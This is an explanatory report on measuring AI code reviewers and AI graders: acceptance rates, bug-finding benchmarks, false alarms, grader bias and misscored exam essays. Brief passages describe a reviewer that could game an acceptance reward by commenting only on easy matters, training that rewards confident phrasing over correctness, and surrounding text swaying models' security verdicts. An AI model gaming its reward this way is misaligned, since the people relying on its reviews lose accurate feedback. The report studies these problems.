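OpenAI and Anthropic publish more flattering figures about their own engineers. According to Trębacz and colleagues, comments from OpenAI's reviewer lead to a code change 52.7% of the time, and over 80% of reactions to them are positive. When Anthropic launched its reviewer, it reported that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

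OpenAI's 52.7% is the easiest of these to compare with the field studies, and it is plausible. The reviewer was newer than most of those in the studies, it could run code, and OpenAI had given up some recall to make its comments more trustworthy. OpenAI's engineers may also be more willing than open-source volunteers to act on comments from their own company's product.

The figure that rose from 16% to 54% is based on pull requests instead of comments, and it measures how much the reviewer commented. Posting more comments of the same quality would raise it, whether or not anyone acted on them.

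### One fix, counted several ways

The example of the programmer at the online shop shows how much these definitions matter. Suppose the AI code reviewer tells her that two discount codes can push the total below zero, and suggests a replacement for one line of the discount function. She agrees, but decides the check belongs in the checkout code, in another file. She adds it there, marks the thread as resolved and does not reply.

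Cynthia and colleagues would count this comment as a success. Zhong and colleagues would count it as an unadopted suggestion because the line in the discount function never changed. Sun and colleagues would also count it as a failure, since they looked for later changes only in the reviewed file. It would probably fail by Atlassian's measure too. Lin and colleagues would exclude it because she did not reply, although they would have counted it as accepted if she had typed "fixed".

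| Source | What counts as success | Comments included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The merged code follows a specific suggestion | English comments by four tools in merged pull requests | 0.9–19.2%, by tool |
| Zhong and colleagues | The same line becomes more like the suggested code | AI comments with replacement code | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer replies that they have acted or will act | Comments with a reply | 36.4% |
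| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The developer changes the commented lines in the next commit | Comments that passed a filter | 38.7% |
| OpenAI | The comment leads to a code change | Comments by its own reviewer | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | Comments by three tools | 54.8–72.9%, by tool |

### The comments that nobody answered

The CodeRabbit figures depend the most on which comments are included. The 239 projects contained 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, and developers replied to 31,073 of them, or about 9%. Explicit acceptances make up 3.4% of all comments and explicit rejections 5.3%. The true acceptance rate would be 3.4% if developers ignored every comment they didn't reply to, and 94% if they acted on all of those comments. Neither extreme is believable, but the replies alone don't show where between them the true rate falls.

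The replies may overstate how often developers reject comments. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees may feel she should explain why to her colleagues. On the other hand, developers may not bother to answer a comment that is obviously useless.

The lack of a reply to an AI comment is also weak evidence that the developer agreed with it. Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of conversations begun by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. If comments containing replacement code went unanswered at the same rate, about 75,000 of them got no reply. Developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions in total, so they could have adopted at most a fifth of the unanswered ones. Some of the rest may have led to a different fix, but developers probably did not act on most of them.

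The same problem affects Anthropic's figure of under 1%, because engineers who see a wrong finding may move on without marking it as incorrect. Suppose a reviewer posts 1,000 findings, 200 of which are false alarms, and engineers mark one false alarm in 25. They will mark eight findings, or 0.8%, although 20% were wrong. Atlassian gave its engineers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and found that they rarely clicked either. A rate of under 1% is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's verification step removed nearly all the false alarms, unless we also know how often its engineers mark findings they believe are wrong. The step may have worked that well, and Anthropic's engineers may be more conscientious than Atlassian's.

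OpenAI's 80% figure has a similar weakness. It is a share of reactions, so it excludes comments that nobody reacted to.

A company could avoid both problems by having developers record a decision on every comment they see. The rejection rate would then be a share of all the comments they saw. This would take developers some time, and those who have to click something before moving on may do so without much thought. The decisions would also cover only the comments that passed the reviewer's filter.

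### More comments, lower relevance

If developers ignore most comments, one remedy would be to post fewer. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, found some support for this in 7,416 comments on pull requests that AI agents had written. GPT-5.1 scored each comment from 1 to 10 for its relevance to the code change. The more comments a pull request received from bots, the lower their average relevance, with a rank correlation of −0.2. (A correlation of −1 would mean that every increase in the number of comments came with a drop in relevance, and 0 would mean no such tendency.)

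This relationship is weak, with the number of comments accounting for about 4% of the variation in the relevance rankings. Still, one would expect relevance to decline if a reviewer reports its best findings first and doubtful ones later. Pull requests with more comments also took slightly longer to merge, but a large or messy pull request would probably attract more comments and take longer anyway.

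In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests by AI agents. They found that 45.20% of those with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68.37% of those with comments only from people. They suggest that low-quality comments contribute to the difference. To test this, they searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words connected with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60.2% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words.

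However, Chowdhury and colleagues did not score the comments on merged pull requests for comparison, and those might have been just as noisy. The difference in merge rates also has a simpler possible explanation. People are more likely to comment on a pull request they care about, so one that only bots commented on may have been unwanted from the start.

### Is an accepted comment a correct one?

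All of these studies use the developer's response as the reference label. That is a reasonable way to measure whether the tool is useful to the people who have it, but a less reliable way to measure whether its comments are true.

Developers often reject comments that are right. In Lin and colleagues' data, 42% of rejections were due to the code author's deliberate design choices or personal preferences, and in most of these cases nobody disputed what CodeRabbit had said about the code. If every comment that developers did not call a false alarm was correct, then about 76% of the comments they answered were correct, more than twice CodeRabbit's acceptance rate. Developers may also have been wrong to call some comments false alarms. Trębacz made this mistake with several comments on her own code, and feedback at Atlassian included an admission that the AI had been right and the developers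 wrong.

Developers can also accept comments that are wrong. These mistakes are harder to detect because the code changes and the thread closes, just as they would after a correct comment. Accepting is often the easiest response, especially when the reviewer has written the replacement code. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of comments with ready-made code and 64.6% of those without. Convenience may explain part of the difference, but reviewers may also offer replacement code mainly for simple problems with obvious fixes.

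Zhong and colleagues measured how adopted suggestions changed the code, using 2,125 from AI reviewers and 1,257 from people. The AI suggestions added more branches (points where the program chooses between paths) and about twice as many statements on average. Extra branches can handle cases the author forgot, but they can also be needless checks for situations that never arise. The adoption rate counts both kinds the same way.

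One Atlassian engineer's response to an AI comment fits neither category: "Good suggestion. Incorrect. But highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself." The AI's comment was a false alarm, but it showed that the code was confusing enough to need an explanation. If the engineer then added an explanation to those lines, the AI's comment could easily have counted as a success.

A company that rewards its AI reviewer for getting comments accepted may also get a reviewer that sticks to easy subjects. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, comments that gave no explanation had an unusually high success rate of 83.7%, and 89% of them concerned matters such as documentation, layout and names, so a reviewer that posted only comments like these would score well.

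Filters that predict rejection carry a related risk of removing comments that developers would have accepted or discussed. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict whether a developer would reject a comment, given the comment and the code it refers to. The best model caught 87% of rejected comments, with a precision of 68% and an F1 of 76%. A filter that discarded every comment would have an F1 of 72% if developers rejected 56.3% of comments, as they did in the whole dataset. At that rate, in every 1,000 comments, the trained filter would remove about 490 of the 563 that developers rejected, but also more than half of those they accepted or discussed (about 230 of 437).

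Such a cut would raise the acceptance rate from 44% to 74%, because developers had accepted or found worth discussing about 207 of the roughly 280 remaining comments. Any real defects flagged in the 230 discarded comments would now be missed, and the acceptance rate would not reflect those misses.

The acceptance rate also doesn't reflect defects the reviewer missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, if another 200 of the changes without comments had contained serious defects, the acceptance rate would still have been 42%, but recall would have fallen from 33% to 11%.

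## How many defects do AI code reviewers miss, and how much correct code do they reject?

To count the defects that AI reviewers miss, researchers test them on code with known problems. In two such tests from 2026, the best systems found about a third of the problems. In a separate experiment on much simpler programs, the models mostly erred by rejecting correct code.

### Tracing a repaired bug to its source

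CR-Bench-v2, the test by Pereira and colleagues, takes its bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with the code change that resolved it.

One case comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When Django turns a web address in a text into a link, it leaves any punctuation after the address out of the link. Web pages write some characters as codes, such as "&amp;lt;" for "<". Django's function counted characters in the version without codes but then cut the version with codes, so the cut could fall in the wrong place and leave stray letters such as "lt" outside the link.

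To find the origin of such a bug, the researchers ran git blame on the lines that the repair had altered. This command shows which earlier change last modified each line. They then used GitHub's records to find the pull request that contained this change, and kept a case only if it led to exactly one pull request. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded cases that did not look like repairs of earlier mistakes, such as new features. It also wrote a short description of each remaining bug and rated its severity.

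The reviewer under test receives the original pull request, with no hint that it contains a bug. It succeeds if at least one of its comments identifies the known bug. Its recall on these bugs is the share of cases in which it succeeds.

The filters reduced 2,294 SWE-bench cases to 584. Pereira and colleagues have so far reported results on 174 of them, taken from a part of SWE-bench that people had checked by hand.

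The people who reviewed the original pull requests, which averaged 36 comments each, missed all of these bugs. They would therefore score zero on this test, so a system that finds a third of the bugs finds a third of what those reviewers missed. These bugs are probably harder to find than typical defects, so a system's recall on all the defects in new code could well be higher.

Some of the bugs may be impossible to find from the pull request. Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether a more careful review might have prevented each bug, but it saw only the bug report and the fix, not the original pull request. Git blame can also point to the wrong change, because the last person to modify a line may only have moved or reformatted code that was already faulty.

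### A third of the defects

Pereira and colleagues tested four language models in two simple designs. In the first, the model reads the diff once and lists the problems it finds. The second adds a step in which the model gets its review back with a warning that it probably missed important bugs, and searches again. The model cannot run code or open other files in either design, so it has less information than the commercial reviewers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Pereira and colleagues also tested one commercial product, Gemini Code Assist.

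| System | Known bugs found, one pass | Known bugs found, with self-review | Comments judged useful, one pass | Comments judged useful, with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | | 78.0% | |

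With only 174 cases, the figures for the best systems could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the test can't show which of the two GPT-5 systems is better. All four models did better with self-review, but GPT-5.2's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

A comment counts as useful if it makes any valid point, for example about style or speed, so Gemini Code Assist could score well on usefulness while rarely mentioning the bug that later had to be fixed.

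The GPT-5 systems found a larger share of the high-severity bugs than of the medium-severity ones. With self-review, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the 56 high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the 105 medium-severity bugs, while GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. Nearly half of the high-severity bugs are reliability problems such as crashes, which may be easier to foresee from the code than a slightly wrong result. The two smaller models showed no clear difference by severity.

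Even so, both GPT-5 systems missed more than half of the severe bugs. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, raising recall from 33% to 47% would lower the share of clean verdicts that are wrong from 7.3% to 5.8%. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what gets merged.

### Who decides whether a comment found the bug?

The reviewers wrote too many comments for people to check them all; one of them, GPT-5.2 with self-review, wrote about 1,600. So three AI graders (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) compared each comment with the description of the known bug and labeled it a hit, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise.

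The graders mostly agreed about how many bugs the reviewers had found. Pereira and colleagues had each grader use three different prompts to grade GPT-5.2's comments. Across the nine combinations of grader and prompt, the share of known bugs found with self-review ranged from 29.3% to 34.5%. The share of comments graded useful varied much more, from 43.8% to 99.4% with self-review and from 15.4% to 99.1% for single-pass reviews.

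The likely reason is that the description of the bug gives a grader something definite to look for, whereas usefulness is largely a matter of taste. The main grading prompt also reserves "noise" for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful, which probably raises the scores. Gemini Code Assist's 78.0% averages three grades ranging from 58.1% to 98.1%, so it is weak evidence on its own. The finding that the tool missed more than 90% of the bugs is much more reliable.

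*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), published in March, was the first version of the test. The best system then was also GPT-5.2 with self-review, and it found almost the same share of bugs, 32.8%. But self-review lowered the share of useful comments from 83.6% to 66.1%, and the researchers concluded that a reviewer that searches harder for bugs also produces more noise. In the November version, self-review slightly raised the share of useful comments. Since this measure depends so heavily on the grader and its prompt, neither result is strong evidence about whether the trade-off exists.

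The first version also reported precision of 3% to 5%. This figure greatly understates how many comments were correct, because any comment that did not match the one labeled bug was counted as wrong, even if it described another real problem. The second version omits the figure.

Two software engineers and a technical director independently labeled 60 comments by GPT-5.2 to check the graders against people. Pairs of these experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label 71.7% of the time, but all three experts only 28.3% of the time.

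Pereira and colleagues then used a statistical test of whether an AI grader can replace an expert. The test leaves out each expert in turn and compares how well that expert and the AI agree with the other two. It also gives the AI a bonus, between 0 and 1, to reflect the cost of the expert's time. With a bonus of 0.2 or less, Claude beat none of the experts. With 0.3, it beat two of the three, and with 0.5 it beat all of them. The researchers call Claude a justified substitute once cost is taken into account, but the results are also consistent with Claude being somewhat worse than an expert and far cheaper.

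When Claude Sonnet 4.5 misgraded a comment that had found the bug, it usually labeled it a valid suggestion about something else, so the reported recall may be slightly too low. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the bug descriptions, and may favor comments with similar phrasing. The experts checked only one grader, on comments from one reviewer.

### Turning human comments into tests

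Another approach is to let a program decide whether the AI reviewer found the problem. The c-CRAB benchmark does this by turning human reviewers' comments into executable tests (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026, *Code Review Agent Benchmark*).

One of these comments concerned python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots on the messaging service Telegram. A chatbot can show its users a keyboard, which the program stores as a list of rows, each a list of buttons. A pull request added a check to reject keyboards with too many levels of nesting. The check looked up the first button in the first row. A human reviewer pointed out that the code did not first check that the row was a list. Given `[1]`, where the "row" is a number, the function would crash instead of rejecting the input.

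Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a test for this problem. The test calls the function with `[1]` and passes only if the function returns "false" without crashing. A valid test had to fail before the code was changed to address the human comment and pass afterwards.

The benchmark then gives the same pull request to an AI reviewer. Codex warned that malformed inputs such as `[]`, `[[]]` or `[1]` could cause errors. Claude Code, a separate coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used this comment to revise the function without seeing the test. The revised function passed, so the benchmark credited Codex with finding the problem. A common measure of shared phrases scored the similarity between the human and Codex comments at zero out of 100, because they described the same bug in different words. Earlier benchmarks that relied on such measures would have counted Codex's comment as a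 failure.

The researchers started with 1,313 human comments. They kept a comment only if it raised a specific problem, GPT-5.2 could turn it into a valid test, and the coding agent could resolve the problem when it read the comment. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect its text (192) | All tests (234) |
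|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together, the four tools led to fixes that passed 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). If their successes had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 69%, so the tools tended to miss the same problems.

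The human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB only because the benchmark consists entirely of problems they raised, and they may have missed many others. c-CRAB therefore measures how often AI reviewers notice problems that people also noticed, whereas CR-Bench-v2 tests them on problems that people missed. The best score on each is about a third, which may be a coincidence.

More than four fifths of the tests never run the code under review. They search its text for a particular change, so they can unfairly fail a reviewer that found the problem but proposed another solution. In a pull request for the analytics software PostHog, a human reviewer objected to a field that allowed only 200 characters and asked for a TextField instead. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, and it failed because the test looked for the word "TextField" in the code. The human's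 solution was better, because text can still exceed a higher limit, but it would be misleading to say that Claude Code missed the problem.

Codex, PR-Agent and Claude Code each passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code, although Codex wrote only a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. Codex came last of the four tools overall because it did badly on the tests that inspect text. A team that mainly wants to catch faulty behavior might therefore prefer Codex to Claude Code.

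The tools did best on problems with correctness and unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. Many of the human reviewers' comments depended on a project's own conventions. In one project, the reviewer asked the author to check for Google Colab the same way the existing code did. The author's version may have worked equally well, and an AI reviewer would have had no reason to object unless it knew the convention.

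A tool that scores low on c-CRAB may still make other useful comments. Two annotators examined 92 AI comments on six of the pull requests and judged 84% of them useful.

### Would newer models do better?

CR-Bench-v2 came out in November 2026, but its strongest reviewer ran on GPT-5.2, a model from 2025. The c-CRAB results date from March 2026. In GitHub's own benchmark, a pair of newer models caught about two thirds of the critical bugs, twice the overall share that the best systems found in CR-Bench-v2. Better models probably explain part of this difference, but GitHub used different cases, counted only critical bugs and tested its own product, so the comparison can't show how much.

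A model could also score higher on CR-Bench-v2 because it saw some of the projects, bugs and repairs in training, since all of them are public. A newer model could then find more of the bugs without being better at reviewing new code.

Both benchmarks consist of open-source Python projects. Django and the mathematics library SymPy supply more than half of the 174 cases in CR-Bench-v2. Results could be quite different for other languages or for a company's private code. CR-Bench-v2 also has only one labeled bug per case, so it can't measure how many of the other bugs in a pull request a reviewer finds.

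### Rejecting correct programs

These benchmarks provide little information about how often a reviewer rejects correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) studied this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. A model received the written requirement and one of the programs, and had to decide whether the program met the requirement without running any tests.

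The researchers used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The results for GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks, were:

| Prompt | Correct programs accepted | Correct programs rejected (false alarms) | Buggy programs accepted (misses) | Buggy programs rejected |
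|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 121 | 43 | 4 | 160 |
| Verdict and explanation | 68 | 96 | 0 | 164 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 44 | 120 | 0 | 164 |

(Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a "false negative", because for them a positive result is a program that meets the requirement.)

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught every bug but rejected 73% of the correct programs. The pattern was similar on MBPP, a larger set of simple tasks, where it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184.

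In practice, this change would add even more false alarms for each extra defect caught, because half of the programs in the experiment were buggy and most code changes are not. If GPT-4o reviewed the 1,000 changes in the earlier example with the same error rates, the shortest prompt would catch 98 of the 100 defects and produce about 236 false alarms. The longest prompt would catch all 100 but produce about 659 false alarms, over 400 more.

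The other models reacted less strongly, except for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each one rejected:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
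| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Asking only for an explanation reduced false alarms in some cases, for Gemini on this set of tasks and for Mistral on all three. Asking for a fix too produced more false alarms than the shortest prompt for all five models on all three sets.

This last result is not fully secure, because Jin and Chen reported different starting figures for the same longest prompt when they later tested whether running the proposed fixes could correct false alarms. On HumanEval, Claude rejected 46.0% of correct programs instead of 36.0%, and Gemini rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%. With the later figures, the longest prompt no longer increases Gemini's false alarms. The effect on GPT-4o and Llama is far too large for differences of this size to erase.

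Two things may explain why asking for a fix makes a model stricter. The longest prompt gives further instructions only for a "no" answer, which may suggest that "no" is expected. A model that has to propose a fix may also look for something to change.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false alarms, cases where a model rejected correct code, by the main reason given. Nearly half cited a supposed logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the false alarms reported bugs that did not exist. GPT-4o sometimes answered "no" and then described the program as correct in its explanation.

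Models that correctly rejected a buggy program could also misdiagnose the bug. Their explanations described the visible symptom correctly more than 90% of the time, but identified the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. One buggy program was supposed to count the digits in a number, but its loop stopped at 12 instead of 0. The model noticed that the count would be wrong, but blamed missing logic instead of the incorrect 12. A programmer who followed this explanation might have rewritten much more than necessary.

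These error rates are not a reliable guide to current code reviewers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had to give a verdict on every program, and the programs were short, self-contained functions. Commercial reviewers can often read other files or run code, and many try to disprove each finding in a second step. But they often have to explain each problem and suggest a fix, so their designers have good reason to check whether these instructions increase false alarms.

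### The same code with different wording around it

AI reviewers usually read more than the code. CodeRabbit, for example, also reads the pull request's title and description, and other systems add the results of earlier scans. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information changes a model's verdict on whether code has a security hole. They gave eight models the same code in three programming languages and changed only the text around it.

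In one comparison, the text attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. In another, an earlier analysis had supposedly found the code either safe or vulnerable. A third changed the task's wording, for instance by asking the model either to verify that the code met security standards or to identify threats.

All eight models were affected. The average shift between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models flagged less code after reassuring information and more after alarming information, but some did the reverse when the information concerned the author or an earlier verdict.

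Alarming text did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. It raised recall and false alarms by similar amounts, and precision hardly changed. Models often switched their verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual vulnerability. A test that recorded only the verdict would count this as a success, even though the programmer still wouldn't know what to fix.

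## How do AI systems grade answers, and how far can the grades be trusted?

The AI graders in CR-Bench-v2 could compare each review comment with a written description of the known bug. Graders usually have less to check an answer against. An essay has no single right version, and a chatbot's reply can be accurate but unhelpful. AI graders are fairly consistent when they compare two systems over hundreds of answers, but they are much less consistent on a single answer, which matters when a student's result depends on one.

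### One answer, graded three ways

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can return a jacket she bought in the sale. The shop takes back sale items within 14 days, but only for store credit. The chatbot replies, "Yes, you can return it within 14 days."

One way to grade this reply is to compare it with a reference answer, such as "Yes, within 14 days, for store credit," and check whether the two mean the same thing. A grader that can only output "right" or "wrong" has to decide whether leaving out the store credit makes the reply wrong, and two sensible graders could disagree.

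A rubric, or marking scheme, can settle this in advance. The shop's rubric might give one point for saying a return is possible, one for the time limit and one for the store credit, in which case the reply would score 2 out of 3. Rubrics also suit essays, where they describe what strong or weak writing looks like.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two replies and chooses the better one. The chatbot's reply would lose to one that also mentioned store credit and beat one that said sale items were final. The grader needs no marking scheme, but its verdict doesn't show whether either reply was good enough to send. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also points out that this method is of little use when there is only one answer to grade.

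### Benchmarks, training and exams

Many AI benchmarks use pairwise grading. Arena-Hard, for example, has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. An AI grader compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and a program turns the verdicts into a ranking. This takes far less time than having people read thousands of answers.

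Developers also use AI graders to score a model's answers during training, much as OpenAI does with its training checker for code. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) notes that these graders stand in for human preferences. A grader's random errors should partly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent preference, such as one for confident phrasing, would not. Training would then push the model to sound confident whether or not its answers were right.

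Schools used automated marking before language models existed. Older scoring engines learn from thousands of essays marked by people, and give each new essay the score that people gave similar ones. The Center for Assessment (2026) notes that language models now supplement these engines for essays, short answers and spoken responses. Texas officials say their engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT. The two exam cases below are therefore evidence about automated marking in general, and only indirectly about language models.

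### The misscored essays in Massachusetts

In July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' state exam scores did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent regraded three of the essays. She found one score off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the Massachusetts education department confirmed a temporary technical issue had led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The department described this as one or two students per affected district, but the totals work out to nearly ten essays per district. The testing contractor, Cognia, had the essays rescored, and the department considered the issue resolved by early August, before the fall, when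 families usually receive the full reports.

The state did have a human check on the engine. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, both a person and the engine mark every grade 10 essay, but a person marks only 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8.

If the errors were spread evenly over the lower grades, the 10% sample should have contained about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. But fewer than one in 500 essays was affected, so these cases could easily have been lost among ordinary disagreements between the engine and the human scorers. A sample of this size can give a good estimate of how well the engine marks on average, but it can't correct individual errors in the 90% of essays that nobody reads again. In this case, it took a teacher who knew the pupils' work to notice something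 wrong.

Earlier tests of the engine had gone well. In a memo to the state's education board, the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) described very high agreement between the engine and expert scorers on one essay question, and a larger trial in which the engine scored close to 400,000 responses. Those tests measured how well the engine marks when working normally, so they did not show how often it would malfunction.

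### Rescoring in Texas

Texas has used a scoring engine for written answers in its STAAR exams since December 2023, and people review about a quarter of the scores. School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that requests for the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

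The one-in-five figure is not the engine's error rate, because districts presumably picked answers they thought deserved more. The reviews changed fewer than 0.5% of all written answers in the reading exams, but that isn't the error rate either, because the rescoring covered only the answers districts picked. Medical screening has the same verification bias, but here the school chooses which cases to verify, and because it wants higher scores, it has little reason to query one that is too high.

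The engine had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people the other 42%. People account for a larger share of these corrections than of the scores they review, but this doesn't show that they mark worse than the engine, because the engine sends them the answers it has low confidence in, which are probably harder to mark. The Texas Education Agency's own evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine did poorly on these answers, as expected if it is sending people the right ones. The agency concluded that the mixed system was accurate and fair overall.

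Texas has since added a check that doesn't depend on complaints. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the state rescores the essays of students who are one point short of a higher level, beginning with the high-school exams of December 2025. This directs human effort to cases where a single point changes the result. However, it helps only students whose scores are too low, and a student who reached the higher level because the engine gave an extra point would keep that level.

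### Raw agreement and order effects

The exam engines learned from human marks. A language model can grade with only a prompt, so its users need other evidence that its grades are sound. They most often use the percentage of its verdicts that match people's, but this figure can be misleading.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 graders on three sets of answer pairs. Two of these sets show the problem well. The labels in MT-Bench record which answer people preferred, while those in JudgeBench record which answer is objectively correct. Four of the graders did as follows:

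| Grader | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Raw agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Choices for its favored position, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.875 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 0.578 | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.283 | 55.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.289 | 69.2% |

On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B appears to grade as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, where a grader has to work out which answer is right, Llama matches the label 66.4% of the time, while guessing would match it about half the time. Raw agreement was higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for every grader on all three sets, by an average of 23.7 percentage points on JudgeBench.

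The last column shows the effect of answer order. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. A grader that judged only the content would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time.

Qwen was also one of the most repeatable graders in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that it gives the same verdicts on every run. A grader can be highly repeatable and still have a strong order bias, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same combination. A company that tested graders only for repeatability might therefore choose one of the worst.

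Swapping the order of the two answers also shows which verdicts depend on it. The median grader changed its choice on 9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o-mini changed its choice on 38% of the JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their choices less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so a harder task doesn't always make the problem worse. A designer can run every comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

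Some of the newer models can reason before they answer, but Norman and colleagues switched that step off in these tests from spring 2026. Those models could do better with reasoning on.

### Asking the same question again

To measure how much a grader varies from run to run, researchers give it the same material many times. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate of a question is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

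flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

If a grader prefers answer A in 40 runs and answer B in 10, the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across all the questions.

That average comes mainly from a minority of questions. The median flip rates of the two graders were 4% and 6%, but eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20% for each grader. One question reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

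Yagubyan also made the test hard by choosing answers of similar quality, and both graders are small, older models. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of the flips are probably order effects rather than random variation. When the graders scored each answer separately, the two answers' scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average, so many of the unstable verdicts may be choices between answers that were about equally good.

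A newer and larger model was steadier, but not fully stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, ten times each, with its temperature at zero. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. At zero, the output should in theory be the same every time, but small differences in how the provider's computers process requests can still change it. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The average disagreement rate over all 50 prompts was 6.4%, and the same model won overall in every run.

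*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that repeating an Arena-Hard comparison under identical conditions changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If 106 of 500 outcomes change, 55 in favor of one model and 51 in favor of the other, the net change is four prompts, or 0.8 points. The two models in this test were about equally good, and the researchers expect less instability when one model is clearly better.

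Whether the overall score is stable also depends on what changes. Using a different grader moved it by up to four points, so a published lead of three points could come from the choice of grader. A developer who wants to know which prompts a new model fails can't tell new failures from ordinary variation without repeating the test.

Rubric grades, like pairwise ones, can change when the same answer is graded again. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna judged 82 answers against rubric criteria twice and repeated its verdict on 71 of them. Another system, Jev, outputs a probability that the answer meets the criterion. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items. For each of those items, its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, so its probabilities showed which verdicts were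 likely to change.

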